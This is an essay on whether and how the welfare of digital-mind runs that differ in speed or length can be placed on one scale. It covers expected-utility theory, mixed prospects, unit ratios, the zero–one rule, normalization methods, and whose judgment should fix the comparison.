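# Comparing welfare across runs of a digital mind that differ in length

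## What is being compared when two runs differ in length?

A digital mind is a mind that a computer program realises, roughly as a brain realises a human mind. If such minds can exist, they differ from people in a way that creates a problem for any theory of welfare, because someone can run the same mind for an hour or for decades, at high or low speed. Each run may go well or badly for the mind. To say how much better one run goes than another, we need a scale of welfare that covers both, and it is hard to see where that scale would come from. If a mind only ever chooses among one-hour runs, we can learn a good deal from its choices about how those runs compare with each other, but nothing about how an hour compares with a decade.

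One proposed remedy is to look for gambles between short and long runs that are equally good for the mind, and to calculate the exchange rate between the two scales from the probabilities. The literature on digital minds does not appear to fully describe this procedure. Its parts come from decision theory, welfare economics and health economics, and whether they are compatible depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

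### Minds, runs and steps

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including AI systems and brain simulations. They surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters early in 2025. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 65% that one will exist by 2100, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible or important. To compare runs, we need only suppose, for argument's sake, that some program realises a mind and that things can go well or badly for it, so the comparison does not depend on these estimates.

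The easiest digital mind to picture is an upload, or whole brain emulation. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) describes a hypothetical procedure in which technicians scan a brain finely enough to capture its neurons and their connections, combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and implement the result on a computer. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes a simulated brain as a program that advances through a sequence of states, which represent the states of a thinking brain. A *step* is one update of the program's state, and a *run* is one execution of the program from start to stop. The *clock time* of a run is how long it lasts by an ordinary clock beside the computer.

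*Felt duration*, which is harder to define, is how long an experience seems to last to the one having it, as distinct from how long she believes it lasts. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) gives the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, both during the pain and ever after, that it lasted no more than five. Her mistake does not make the pain any shorter. Mogensen also cites experiments in which people's reports of time dragging or flying were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound had lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. Philosophers disagree about what the feeling of duration consists in.

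Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a related term, "subjective time", which readers can easily mistake for felt duration. They distinguish it from anyone's estimate or perception of how fast time flows. They say a stimulant may make thoughts race without much changing the speed of the brain's basic computations, so the rate of subjective time hardly changes. Subjective time in their sense seems to track the number of steps, regardless of how long the time feels.

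Welfare is how well or badly things go for someone from the standpoint of her own good. Theories differ on whether it consists of pleasure and pain, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. *Momentary welfare* is how well things are going for the mind at a given time in the run. The *welfare of a whole run* is how good or bad the run is for the mind from start to stop. Defining this as the sum of momentary welfare would assume a substantive claim that can be false. An achievement, for instance, may make a run better without doing so at any particular moment.

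### Speed, steps and copies

Suppose a program completes 1,000 steps a second and runs for an hour, making 3.6 million steps. We could increase the running time, the total number of steps, or both tenfold. If we slowed the computer to a tenth of its speed, the same steps would take ten hours. If we ran ten copies side by side for an hour, they would complete 36 million steps in total. If we ran one copy at the original speed for ten hours, it would also complete 36 million steps.

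| | Steps in each run | Clock time of each run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original hour | 3.6 million | 1 hour | 1 |
| Same steps, lower speed | 3.6 million | 10 hours | 1 |
| More steps, same speed | 36 million | 10 hours | 1 |
| More copies | 3.6 million | 1 hour | 10 |

Clock time doesn't distinguish the slowed run from the extended run, and a count of computations doesn't distinguish the extended run from the ten copies. The second problem matters for estimates of how much digital mind there will be. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting distinct individuals and counting basic computations. Counting computations avoids having to decide which processes make up one individual, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish one mind that lives ten hours from ten that live an hour each. The phrase "a long run" is also ambiguous unless one specifies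 whether the run has more steps than the short run or takes longer over the same steps.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds with humanlike capabilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, so that one second by the clock is about 17 minutes of subjective time. When somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls.

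The mug example changes the steps as well as the speed. A fast upload that sees the outside world through a camera receives different input at each step than a slow one does, so it passes through different states. Holding the steps fixed requires speeding up or slowing down the surroundings along with the mind, for example by putting the mind in a simulated world on the same computer. Then nothing inside the run indicates how fast the hardware is going.

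Extending a run is a different kind of change because it alters what happens. A mind that runs for ten hours can grow bored in the fifth hour, or finish a task in the ninth that it began in the first. Even if its momentary welfare stayed constant, there would be more experience to evaluate, whether one measures the run in steps or in hours.

It is unclear whether repeating a life adds value. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes an intuition, which it calls replication futility, that once Alice's life has happened, emulating it again adds no value for Alice or for the universe, even though every emulated Alice has the sense of appreciating her life. Someone can hold this view while granting that the repetitions are distinct lives. It is also unclear what should count as a copy. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* describes a second computer that computes nothing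 itself but goes through exactly the same states as the first by copying each one from the first computer's memory, which raises the question of whether there is a second observer. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the old one. A comparison of a short run with a long one can avoid much of this difficulty by supposing that only one of them will happen.

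### The case of Simone

Mogensen uses a thought experiment to isolate speed. Suppose that nanoprobes scattered through the nervous system of a girl called Simone record her neural activity, down to the molecular level, from birth until death. After she dies, people use the recordings to build a detailed digital simulation of that activity. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on the material that carries it, and that the recordings are detailed enough. We may then expect each simulation to create a new person who has the same experiences that Simone had.

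People now run the simulation several times, changing only the hardware's clock speed. On some runs the life is over in less than an hour, and on others it takes decades. (If Simone lived to eighty, a one-hour run goes about 700,000 times as fast as her life did.) The computation is the same each time, and each life feels the same from the inside.

Mogensen asks about the phenomenal component of these people's lifetime welfare, which is the part that depends only on what their experiences are like. This would exclude an achievement whose value lies partly in its effects on the world. The Simone runs match in steps but differ in clock time, and philosophers disagree about whether they also match in this component. Either answer assumes that the welfare of an hour-long run can be compared with that of a run lasting decades, which raises the question of what kind of scale welfare has.

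### What the numbers on a scale can mean

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Temperature can illustrate each type that matters here. Someone who can only feel which of any two baths is warmer has an *ordinal* scale. She may number three baths 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 500, since only the order carries information. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, from 1 to 10, is also ordinal.

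The Celsius scale is an *interval* scale, which means that its unit and its zero are arbitrary but differences can be compared. If three baths are at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, the second gap is twice the first. In Fahrenheit (9/5 of the Celsius figure, plus 32) the same baths are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees, and the second gap, 36 degrees, is still twice the first, 18 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves change in the conversion, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. On the Kelvin scale, where zero is not arbitrary, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the first is about a tenth hotter. Kelvin is a *ratio* scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary.

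Stevens notes that calendar dates form an interval scale, because year zero differs between calendars, while periods of time form a ratio scale. A ten-hour run is therefore ten times as long as a one-hour run. Claiming that it contains ten times as much welfare would need a separate argument, because welfare may not have a scale on which "ten times" means anything.

### Prospects and the scale they yield

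No instrument measures welfare, so we have to build even an interval scale for it indirectly. The standard method in decision theory uses risk. A *prospect* is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a dull hour and a 70% chance of a delightful one. The probabilities may be objective chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be, or somebody's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism doesn't require either reading.

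In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about rankings of prospects. Suppose that a ranking meets a small number of conditions, which amount to a kind of consistency. Then one can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, in such a way that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a prospect with probability p of outcome A and otherwise B, the expected utility is

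p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

The proof shows how to find the numbers. The worst hour-long run on offer gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. For any run in between, the utility is the probability of getting the best run that makes a gamble between the best and the worst rank equally with having that run for certain. For example, if a middling hour ranks equally with a 40% chance of the best hour and a 60% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.4.

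The starting values of 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we had started with 10 and 60, the middling hour would have been 30, and the ranking of prospects would have been the same. In both versions, the step from middling to best is one and a half times the step from worst to middling. The theorem therefore yields an interval scale, on which utilities are unique except for their unit and zero. *Theory of Measurement* describes ordinary temperature the same way, as unique except for its unit and origin.

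Nothing in the mathematics settles what sort of ranking goes in. Readers usually think of preferences, but one can also rank prospects by how good they are *for* someone, and the two rankings can part company. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind a preference that someone press a particular red button at least once. Such a mind might take a duller run in exchange for a better chance that somebody presses the button. It prefers that prospect. Is the prospect better for it? A hedonist would look only at the pleasure and say no. On some theories that tie welfare to satisfied preferences the answer is yes, while others set aside preferences that seem unreasonable. Ignorance can separate the rankings too, since a mind that has only ever run for an hour may badly misjudge what thirty years would be like. For comparisons of welfare the ranking that counts is the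 one by what is better for the mind. Preferences enter as evidence about it or, on some theories, as part of what makes it true. (Whether a utility scale built from that ranking also measures *how much* welfare a run contains is a further matter.)

If every prospect involves only hour-long runs, the theorem gives a scale for them. If every prospect instead involves only thirty-year runs at the same speed, which have far more steps, the theorem gives a second scale with its own unit and zero. We might set both zeros at the *neutral level*, at which a run is neither good nor bad for the mind that has it, but we could still choose each scale's unit freely. Multiplying or dividing every number on the long scale by 50 would not change how prospects of long runs are ranked. So if a good hour and a good thirty years each score 1 on their own scales, it doesn't follow that they are equally good.

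Shulman and Bostrom write that, in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparisons between agents need some additional structure. The same reasoning applies to a single mind if none of its prospects sets a short run against a long one.

We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because we can put both thermometers in the same bath and compare the readings. We can't do the same for welfare if hour-long runs and thirty-year runs each have their own scale, because no run lasts both an hour and thirty years. We would need some other way to convert between the scales.

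## How can mixed prospects put short and long runs on one welfare scale?

### What choices among long runs cannot reveal

The thirty-year runs go at the same speed as the hour-long ones, so they have far more steps. The utility scale for these long runs has an arbitrary unit and zero. If we replace each utility v on it with a × v + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the expected utility of a prospect of long runs changes from E to a × E + b, because the prospect's probabilities add up to 1. This leaves the ranking of prospects by expected utility unchanged. So however many of the mind's choices among long runs we observe, we can't learn from them a, which sets the size of the scale's unit, or b, which shifts its zero.

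Economists and philosophers know this gap from comparisons between people. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A *level comparison* concerns whether one state of affairs is better for Emily than another is for Faruk. A *unit comparison* concerns whether an improvement for Emily is bigger than an improvement for Faruk. Separate rankings for Emily and Faruk provide no obvious basis for either comparison, and the same is true of one ranking of short runs and another of long runs.

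Multiplying both scales by the same factor a is harmless, but multiplying only the long scale is harmful because it changes how many good hours a good thirty years is worth. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026), an economics paper on comparing welfare across different states of an economy, similarly treats a common rescaling as harmless but a factor that varies between states as a different welfare comparison.

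*Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example in which rescaling one person's utilities changes which state of the world has the highest total. One person's utilities for three states, X, Y and Z, are 0, 1 and 3, and another's are 0, 2,000 and 1,000. Y has the highest total, with 2,001 against 1,003 for Z. Dividing the second person's utilities by 1,000 leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but Z now has the highest total, with 4 against 3 for Y. Adding the welfare of short and long runs without knowing the scale factor *a* risks the same reversal.

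### Deriving the unit ratio

To find a, we need a single ranking that includes both short and long runs. Let s0 and s1 be a neutral and a good short run, and l0 and l1 a neutral and a good long run. Consider two mixed prospects, each giving a short run with some probability p and a long run otherwise.

| | With probability p | With probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | good short run (s1) | neutral long run (l0) |
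| Prospect B | neutral short run (s0) | good long run (l1) |

Suppose that we can rank such prospects by how good they are for the mind, leaving aside for now whose judgement we rely on. If the ranking meets the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, one utility function u covers all four runs. We then adjust p until A and B are equally good, which means that their expected utilities are equal:

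p × u(s1) + (1 − p) × u(l0) = p × u(s0) + (1 − p) × u(l1).

Collecting the short runs on one side and the long runs on the other gives

p × [u(s1) − u(s0)] = (1 − p) × [u(l1) − u(l0)].

The *unit ratio*, R, is the gain from neutral to good in the long run divided by the same gain in the short run. So

R = [u(l1) − u(l0)] / [u(s1) − u(s0)] = p / (1 − p).

If the two prospects are equally good at p = 1/2, then R = 1, and making the thirty years good is worth as much as making the hour good. If they are equally good at p = 10/11, then a 10-in-11 chance of improving the hour is worth as much as a 1-in-11 chance of improving the thirty years. The longer improvement is therefore worth ten times as much, so R = 10. When the gap from neutral to good is set at 1 on each scale, R is also the missing factor a.

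In practice we would bound p from above and below. If B is better at p = 0.9, then R is above 9, and if A is better at p = 0.95, then R is below 19.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey used the even-chance case of this algebra in the 1920s to define when two differences in utility are equal. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2019) sets out the derivation. Ramsey required that the event deciding the gamble not matter in itself to the person. A coin toss usually meets this requirement, but if a mind wants someone to press a red button, its gambles should not depend on whether someone presses it.

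Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, derives ratios other than 1 in a similar way. If John is indifferent between an outcome G and a gamble with a chance p of something better and otherwise something worse, then the step up from G to the better outcome is (1 − p)/p times as large as the step from the worse outcome to G. Sevilla notes that this is a ratio of well-being differences only if we assume Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Without that hypothesis, the ratio compares differences in utility, which may or may not correspond to differences in welfare.

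Ramsey and Sevilla had in mind different outcomes for one person and paid no special attention to how long they last. The algebra of the derivation stays the same for runs of different lengths, but it requires a ranking that covers both. The economist John Harsanyi proposed something similar for comparisons between people. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) describes his idea in terms of "histories", which are lives that somebody might lead. An observer ranks gambles over different people's histories, and the utility function that represents this ranking supplies the comparisons. Greaves and Lederman agree that the structure is right. Merely preferring being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish already has the form of a level comparison, and rankings of gambles over such alternatives can also support unit comparisons. A mixed prospect is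 a gamble over two histories of one mind, so evaluating it at least doesn't require imagining being somebody else.

### Very large ratios

Thirty years contain about 262,980 hours. If the gain from neutral to good grew in proportion to the number of steps, R would also be 262,980, and the two prospects would be equally good only when the chance of a long run was about 1 in 263,000. Few judges could tell that chance from 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 400,000, but confusing them would change R by tens of thousands.

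We can avoid such small probabilities by using runs of intermediate length, comparing an hour with a day, a day with thirty days, and thirty days with thirty years. If value were proportional to the number of steps, and speed were constant, the three ratios would be 24, 30 and 365.25, whose product is 262,980. The chances of the longer run would be 1/25, 1/31 and about 1/366. These are much easier to think about, but errors in the ratios multiply, so a judge who overstates each ratio by 20% overstates the product by about 73%.

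The shortcut assumes that each intermediate run has the same value whichever of its neighbours we compare it with. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, prove a similar result for their more general theory of units. When a utility function has a unit in their sense, every chain of measured steps from one outcome to another adds up to the same total. Here we would have to check the assumption by also comparing the first and last runs directly. If the chain gives 262,980 and the direct comparison gives about 5,000, then at least one judgement is wrong or no single utility function fits them all.

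### The unit does not determine the level

Prospects A and B give the same chance of a long run. Suppose we have been undervaluing all long runs, good and neutral alike, and should add b to the utility of each. Both prospects then gain (1 − p) × b, so they are still equally good at the same p, and R does not change. So although R measures how much better a good thirty years is than a neutral thirty years, in units taken from the hour, we can't use it to determine whether a good thirty years is better than a good hour.

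Knowing R is enough for some decisions. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the mind runs for an hour or for thirty years, and its operator has time to prepare pleasant surroundings for only one of these. Each length has a one-half chance whatever the operator does, so only the sizes of the two improvements matter. If the operator can choose the length, it also matters how the two neutral runs compare. Set the neutral hour at 0 and the good hour at 1, and let R be 10. If the supposedly neutral thirty years is also at 0, the good thirty years is at 10, which is much better than the good hour. If the supposedly neutral thirty years is really at −12, the good thirty years is at −2, worse than even the neutral hour.

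The obvious way to fix the level is to compare the dull hour, s0, with the dull thirty years, l0, each for certain. Two neutral runs both score 0 by definition, but we may only have guessed that these two are neutral. If they are equally good, we can give them the same score. If the thirty years is better, we can measure by how much. For example, if it ranks equally with a 30% chance of the good hour and a 70% chance of the dull one, it scores 0.3, and the good thirty years scores 10.3. A tie between the dull runs would show only that they are on the same level. Both might be slightly bad for the mind, and then the common scale would still lack a true zero.

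Caradonna and Raines find the same separation between unit and level. In their theory, choosing a unit determines a utility function up to an additive constant. They also show that a planner who adds up utilities for a fixed group of people never needs the constants, because they change every option's total by the same amount. The constants may not cancel in this way for an operator who decides how many runs of each length to create, because the options contain different runs.

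### Testing the answers with another run

We have used one judgement to find the unit and another to find the level. Two judgements are just enough to fix two unknowns, so we cannot yet check whether the answers are consistent. Almost any pair of answers would have given us a scale, even if the person giving them was guessing.

We can test whether these judgements are consistent by adding an excellent thirty-year run, l2. Suppose that the good thirty-year run ranks equally with an even gamble between the neutral run and the excellent one. The gap from neutral to excellent is then twice the gap from neutral to good, so if R is 10 for the good run, it should be 20 for the excellent run. If l2 replaces l1 in prospect B, the two prospects should therefore be equally good at p = 20/21. If they are instead equally good at p = 15/16, which implies a ratio of 15, the judgements are inconsistent.

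We can also test the answers without a new run. Suppose that s0 and l0 are equally good and R is 10. Then a certain good hour should be as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a good thirty years and a 90% chance of a neutral thirty years. Someone who thinks the chance of a good thirty years must be 25% for the gamble to be as good as the hour is treating the good thirty years as worth four good hours in this comparison and ten elsewhere.

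Failing the test does not show which judgement to give up, and the cause may be that the ranking violates a condition of expected utility theory, not that anyone made a mistake. Passing is only modest evidence for the value of R, because a judge who misunderstands what thirty years would be like could misjudge every prospect consistently.

### The zero–one rule

The *zero–one rule* doesn't use mixed prospects. It scores the best option on every scale 1 and the worst 0. If we apply it separately to short and long runs, the best hour and the best thirty years both score 1, and the worst of each scores 0. The improvement from the worst hour to the best is then exactly as large as the improvement from the worst thirty years to the best. If we put these four runs into prospects A and B, the rule makes R equal to 1 whatever anyone thinks of the prospects.

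For runs between the extremes, R depends on where they fall on their scales. Suppose the neutral run is at 0.5 on both scales, the good hour at 0.8 and the good thirty years at 0.7. R is then 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, so making thirty years good is worth *less* than making an hour good. But the good thirty years might score lower only because so much more could go right in thirty years, which pushes the top of the scale further away, and in that case the rule counts the long run's greater scope against it.

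The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in the journal *Mind* in 1995 that the rule follows from the theory that a person's welfare consists in how far the world satisfies her preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Grilo (2026) posted a language model's summary of the article, and Hausman called the summary accurate. If preference satisfaction is all welfare is, Hausman argues, then two people at the very bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off. Neither has any preference satisfied, so calling Jill worse off than Ira would bring in some other idea of welfare. Likewise, two people at the top must be equally well off. Hausman doesn't appeal to fairness, and he thinks that the rule conflicts with our considered comparisons of how well off people are. He concludes that we should reject the preference theory.

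Hausman's argument probably does not support separate zero–one scales for short and long runs. He applies the rule to a person's ranking of everything she has conceived of, which he distinguishes from scoring the best and worst options available in a particular decision. A mind that can rank an hour against thirty years has a single ranking that contains both, with one top and one bottom, and we would still need mixed prospects to find out where the best hour falls between them. His argument would apply directly here only if the short and long runs belonged to two different minds, each knowing only its own length of run.

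Hausman also concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off under the rule. Merely hearing about thirty-year runs could therefore lower the score of a digital mind's best hour, even though the hour itself hasn't changed.

Other objections to using the rule between people are stronger when it is used between runs. James Griffin held that people do not all reach the same peaks and valleys. Hausman replied that talk of higher peaks assumes something beyond preference satisfaction. For runs, that could obviously be something like how much experience a run contains. Grilo rejects the rule because it would make one bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best as good as one human's. Comparing a one-second run of a single mind with a thirty-year run raises the same worry. Sevilla imagines that John is depressed with the best option open to him while someone else is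 happy with hers, and points out that under the rule this difference cannot affect who is better off.

Hausman also discusses an analogy with chemists who have never calibrated their thermometers against one another, and who might score each liquid 0 at its freezing point and 1 at its boiling point. Ethanol freezes at about −114 degrees Celsius and boils at about 78, so at 20 degrees it would score 0.7, while water at the same temperature would score 0.2. Nobody should conclude that the ethanol is hotter. Hausman replies that it *is* hotter in the only sense these chemists have, and that they need a better concept. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer mixed prospects, which at least try to put short and long runs on a common scale.

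Someone who accepts the preference theory need not accept the rule. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replied in 1996 that Hausman's arguments for it fail. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, deny that it is the only method and list several others, each of which equalises some statistical feature of the scales. Amartya Sen mentioned a method that, for lists of equal length, equalises the distance from the worst option to the average. Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance from the average to the best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equalising variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

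These methods can disagree badly about the same runs. Suppose a mind could have any of four hour-long runs, one miserable and three equally delightful, or any of four thirty-year runs, three equally miserable and one delightful. Each method implies a ratio between the step from miserable to delightful in the thirty-year runs and the corresponding step in the hour-long runs. The ratio is 1 under the zero–one rule and, in this case, under equal variance. It is 3 under Sen's method and one third under Sepielli's.

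The answers also depend on which runs are on the list. If three long runs score 0, 0.5 and 1 under the zero–one rule and the operator deletes the worst, the other two become 0 and 1, and the gap between them doubles. Mixed prospects do not have this problem, because A and B involve only four particular runs. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* reports the same problem with a method that equalises spread. Z beats Y when X, which everyone ranks last, is included, but Z and Y tie when X is removed. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, among methods that respect unanimous rankings, only those that follow a single party's utilities avoid this dependence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reduce it by rescaling once across all the decisions that someone might face. They show that rescaling separately for each decision can lead someone to choose one option over a second,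 the second over a third, and the third over the first.

### Choosing a unit

Caradonna and Raines describe all these methods more generally as attempts to find something outside anyone's preferences that can serve as a shared measure of utility. The simplest case is a good, such as money, when one more unit of it raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start. When such a measure exists, differences on one person's scale are in the same unit as differences on another's, and Caradonna and Raines call the scales comparable.

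With gambles, the unit of welfare can be a shift of probability. Suppose several people rank gambles over the same sums of money, and all prefer more to less. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the smallest sum to the largest, everyone's scale has the same range, and adding up the utilities ranks gambles as adding zero–one scores would. Shifts between other sums lead to Harsanyi's weighted totals of utility, with weights that depend on the shift. A unit that stretches a gamble's distance from the smallest sum by a fixed proportion leads to a rule named after John Nash, which multiplies utilities measured from the worst outcome. On this account, the zero–one rule, Harsanyi's totals and Nash's products all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. When the people's preferences are varied enough, these rules and their combinations are the only possibilities.

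When we apply this to runs, the arbitrary step is deciding which shift of probability among hours counts as the same amount as a given shift among decades, since hours and decades are different prizes. The zero–one rule equates a one-percentage-point shift in probability from the worst hour to the best with a one-point shift from the worst thirty years to the best. We could just as consistently equate a ten-point shift among hours with a one-point shift among decades, which would make the long range ten times as large as the short one.

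Caradonna and Raines accept that where several units are possible, something further is needed to select one, and they do not claim that comparable utilities reflect what anyone feels. They use only each person's ranking of outcomes and set aside preferences about being one person in one outcome rather than another person in another. For a mind that might run for an hour or for thirty years, a ranking of mixed prospects is the counterpart of the preferences they set aside. If we have such a ranking and it passes the consistency tests, we can no longer choose between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 10.

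## Whose indifference counts, and what does it show?

To calculate R, we need two mixed prospects that are equally good for the mind. The judgment that they are equally good could come from the mind while it runs, from a person or program before the run begins, or from an outside observer who takes no part in the run. Or perhaps whether they are equally good doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

### The mind while it runs

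It seems natural to ask the mind, since the welfare in question is its own. The simulation of Simone's life is run once in an hour and once over decades. Suppose that the program's state and input at each step completely determine its next state, and that at step one billion a voice in the simulated world asks her which of two mixed prospects is better. Both runs start in the same state and receive the same input at every step, so they reach step one billion in the same state and give the same answer. The same holds for any other question at any other step.

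Her answer therefore can't depend on the run's speed. She would say the same thing even if the slow run contained thousands of times as much welfare as the fast one. Her answer would show that speed makes no difference to her welfare only if everything that could affect her welfare would also affect what she is disposed to say, and people who think that clock time matters in itself deny this.

An engineer could display an outside clock on a wall in the simulation. The two runs would then receive different input, and her answers might differ. But if the engineer fed the slow run's clock readings to the fast run, the fast run would give the slow run's answers. So she would be reporting what she believes about her speed and whether she thinks speed matters. She may have thought hard about whether it matters, but running at a particular speed gives her no more evidence on that question than a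 philosopher would get from reading about her case.

In a long run that has more steps than the short one, the mind can give different answers, but only after the point where the short run ends. If a thirty-year run begins exactly as an hour-long run does, the mind is in the same state forty minutes into both and gives the same answers. By the thirtieth year the mind knows what decades are like, but its tastes may have changed. It might put R at 10 in the first hour and at 1,000 in the thirtieth year.

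Greaves and Lederman point out that theories which tie welfare to preferences face this problem with anyone whose fundamental preferences change. They find it unappealing to assess a whole life by the preferences held at one moment, but they know of no better proposal. They set the problem aside by assuming preferences stay constant, which would be a strong assumption about a mind that has run for thirty years.

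### Choosing before the run

Before the run starts, we can describe both options to whoever will live through one of them. Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, describes two such choices. He speculates that the rate at which time passes for a person depends on the speed of their mental operations. He defines *supertime* so that exactly one mental operation occurs in each supersecond. A highly alert person therefore goes through more superseconds in a minute than a person under anaesthesia. For a digital mind, supertime would be close to a count of steps.

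In one example, a group of lifelong space travellers is about to split between two ships that will never again communicate with each other or with Earth. The ships will orbit different massive bodies, and because of relativity, lives on one ship will be shorter in Earth time. The lives on the two ships will otherwise be alike, with equally many interesting events.

In the other example, a patient with an incurable disease must choose between two drugs. Either will leave her in a coma, with wonderful dreams, until she dies. One keeps her alive twice as long but halves her brain's speed, so she has the same number of dreams on either. Her friends and family will never know, and no cure will arrive in time. Conitzer grants that a chooser may at first want the longer life, but he argues that on reflection she should be indifferent, or close to it, in both examples.

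The drugs make a better test for digital minds than the ships do, because the two comas differ in length by a clock at the bedside. The two voyages take the same time by a clock beside the traveller, which slows down along with the traveller's brain, and differ only by clocks on Earth. If the patient is indifferent between the drugs both when the dreams are wonderful and when they are neutral, then the two good comas have the same score, the two neutral comas have the same score, and R is 1. Conitzer discusses only wonderful dreams, so his example supports equal scores for the good comas but doesn't address the neutral ones.

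He argues that no compelling reason for a preference remains. Someone who thinks a pleasure is better in itself if it lasts longer by the clock would reply that the extra time is the reason, and nothing in the example forces her to give up that view. The example does show how much of the ordinary wish for a longer life comes from hopes of visits and cures.

*The Value of Time* (2015), a blog post, imagines that before you are born, God offers you a choice between two universes. Your life would go the same in both, except that in one everything happens a trillion times as fast, so an eighty-year life would last about 2.5 thousandths of a second. The author's intuitions are divided. Doubling the length of everything wouldn't seem to improve our lives, so it is hard to see how shortening it could make them worse. But given a choice between an hour of torture and a second of torture with thoughts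 sped up to make it seem like an hour, the author wonders whether it would be unreasonable to choose the shorter one to get it over with.

The author suspects that the conflict comes from two ideas of time. If time really moves from past to future, it may make sense to want to get past a pain quickly. If past and future events are just as real as events in other places, the shorter life seems no worse. The author also considers counting units of experience instead of seconds, but finds no guarantee that experience comes in units. A digital mind's computation does run in steps, but a step need not be a unit of experience.

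Getting the torture over with sooner is an odd advantage, because the victim of the one-second torture has just as many thoughts before it ends as the victim of the hour-long one. It ends sooner only by a clock that she can't consult. The wish to get it over with may depend partly on the chooser's position in time. Conitzer mentions an experiment by Caruso and colleagues in which people thought that fair pay for a task was significantly higher when they imagined doing it in the future than when they imagined having done it in the past. The difference disappeared when they imagined somebody else doing it. A judge with a run still ahead of her may likewise want the pain to be over for reasons that have little to do with how bad it is.

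A person's choice between runs concerns her own welfare only if she survives into the run she chooses. Conitzer's patient survives on either drug, but the chooser in the blog post doesn't exist yet. A program that an operator pauses and resumes on faster or slower hardware looks more like the patient, because each step follows from the one before in the same way at either speed. Simone's case is harder. If each simulation of her life creates a new person, then in ranking those runs before she died, she would have been ranking other people's lives.

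A person might also survive into only one of the runs. Perhaps she would survive an hour-long run, but thirty years would change her so much that somebody else would be there for most of it. She might then favour the hour because it is hers. We can take her ranking at face value only if she survives into both runs. If she survives into neither, she is in the position of an outside observer.

### An outside observer

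Harsanyi's observer ranks gambles over other people's lives by empathy. As Adler explains, she imagines having one person's circumstances and tastes, then another's, and asks which she would prefer. Economists call such rankings *extended preferences*. To find R, the observer would ask whether she would rather face prospect A or prospect B as the digital mind, with that mind's tastes.

Harsanyi thought that all observers would agree. He argued that people's tastes differ because different causes have shaped them, so the differences should disappear if we include those causes in the description of each life. The philosopher John Broome objects that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from him, Olga values intellectual achievement above high earnings and Neil does the opposite. Olga also prefers being an academic whose upbringing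 made her love academic life to being a banker whose upbringing made her love money, and Neil again prefers the reverse. Adding the upbringings doesn't remove their disagreement, because Olga and Neil still judge the fuller descriptions by their own values. Observers of a digital mind could disagree in the same way, with one putting R at 5 and another at 500.

Adler's own objection is that an observer can't take on every trait of the person she imagines being. In his example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Sue could have been richer or more powerful, but plausibly she could not have been born in the first century BC, so she would be comparing two impossible states of affairs. The problem is at least as serious for a human observer who has to imagine being a program that goes through eighty years of experience in an hour.

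Adler considers several solutions. Sue could leave out the traits that she can't have, but those traits may matter to welfare. For an observer of digital minds, they might include the speed of the run. Sue could treat the lives as fiction, but people's tastes in fiction are a poor guide. She might prefer a story in which she becomes a drug addict and dies violently just as she resolves to quit over one about a contented accountant, because the first is more dramatic. She could forget who she is, behind a "veil of ignorance", but she would lose information that a well-informed preference requires.

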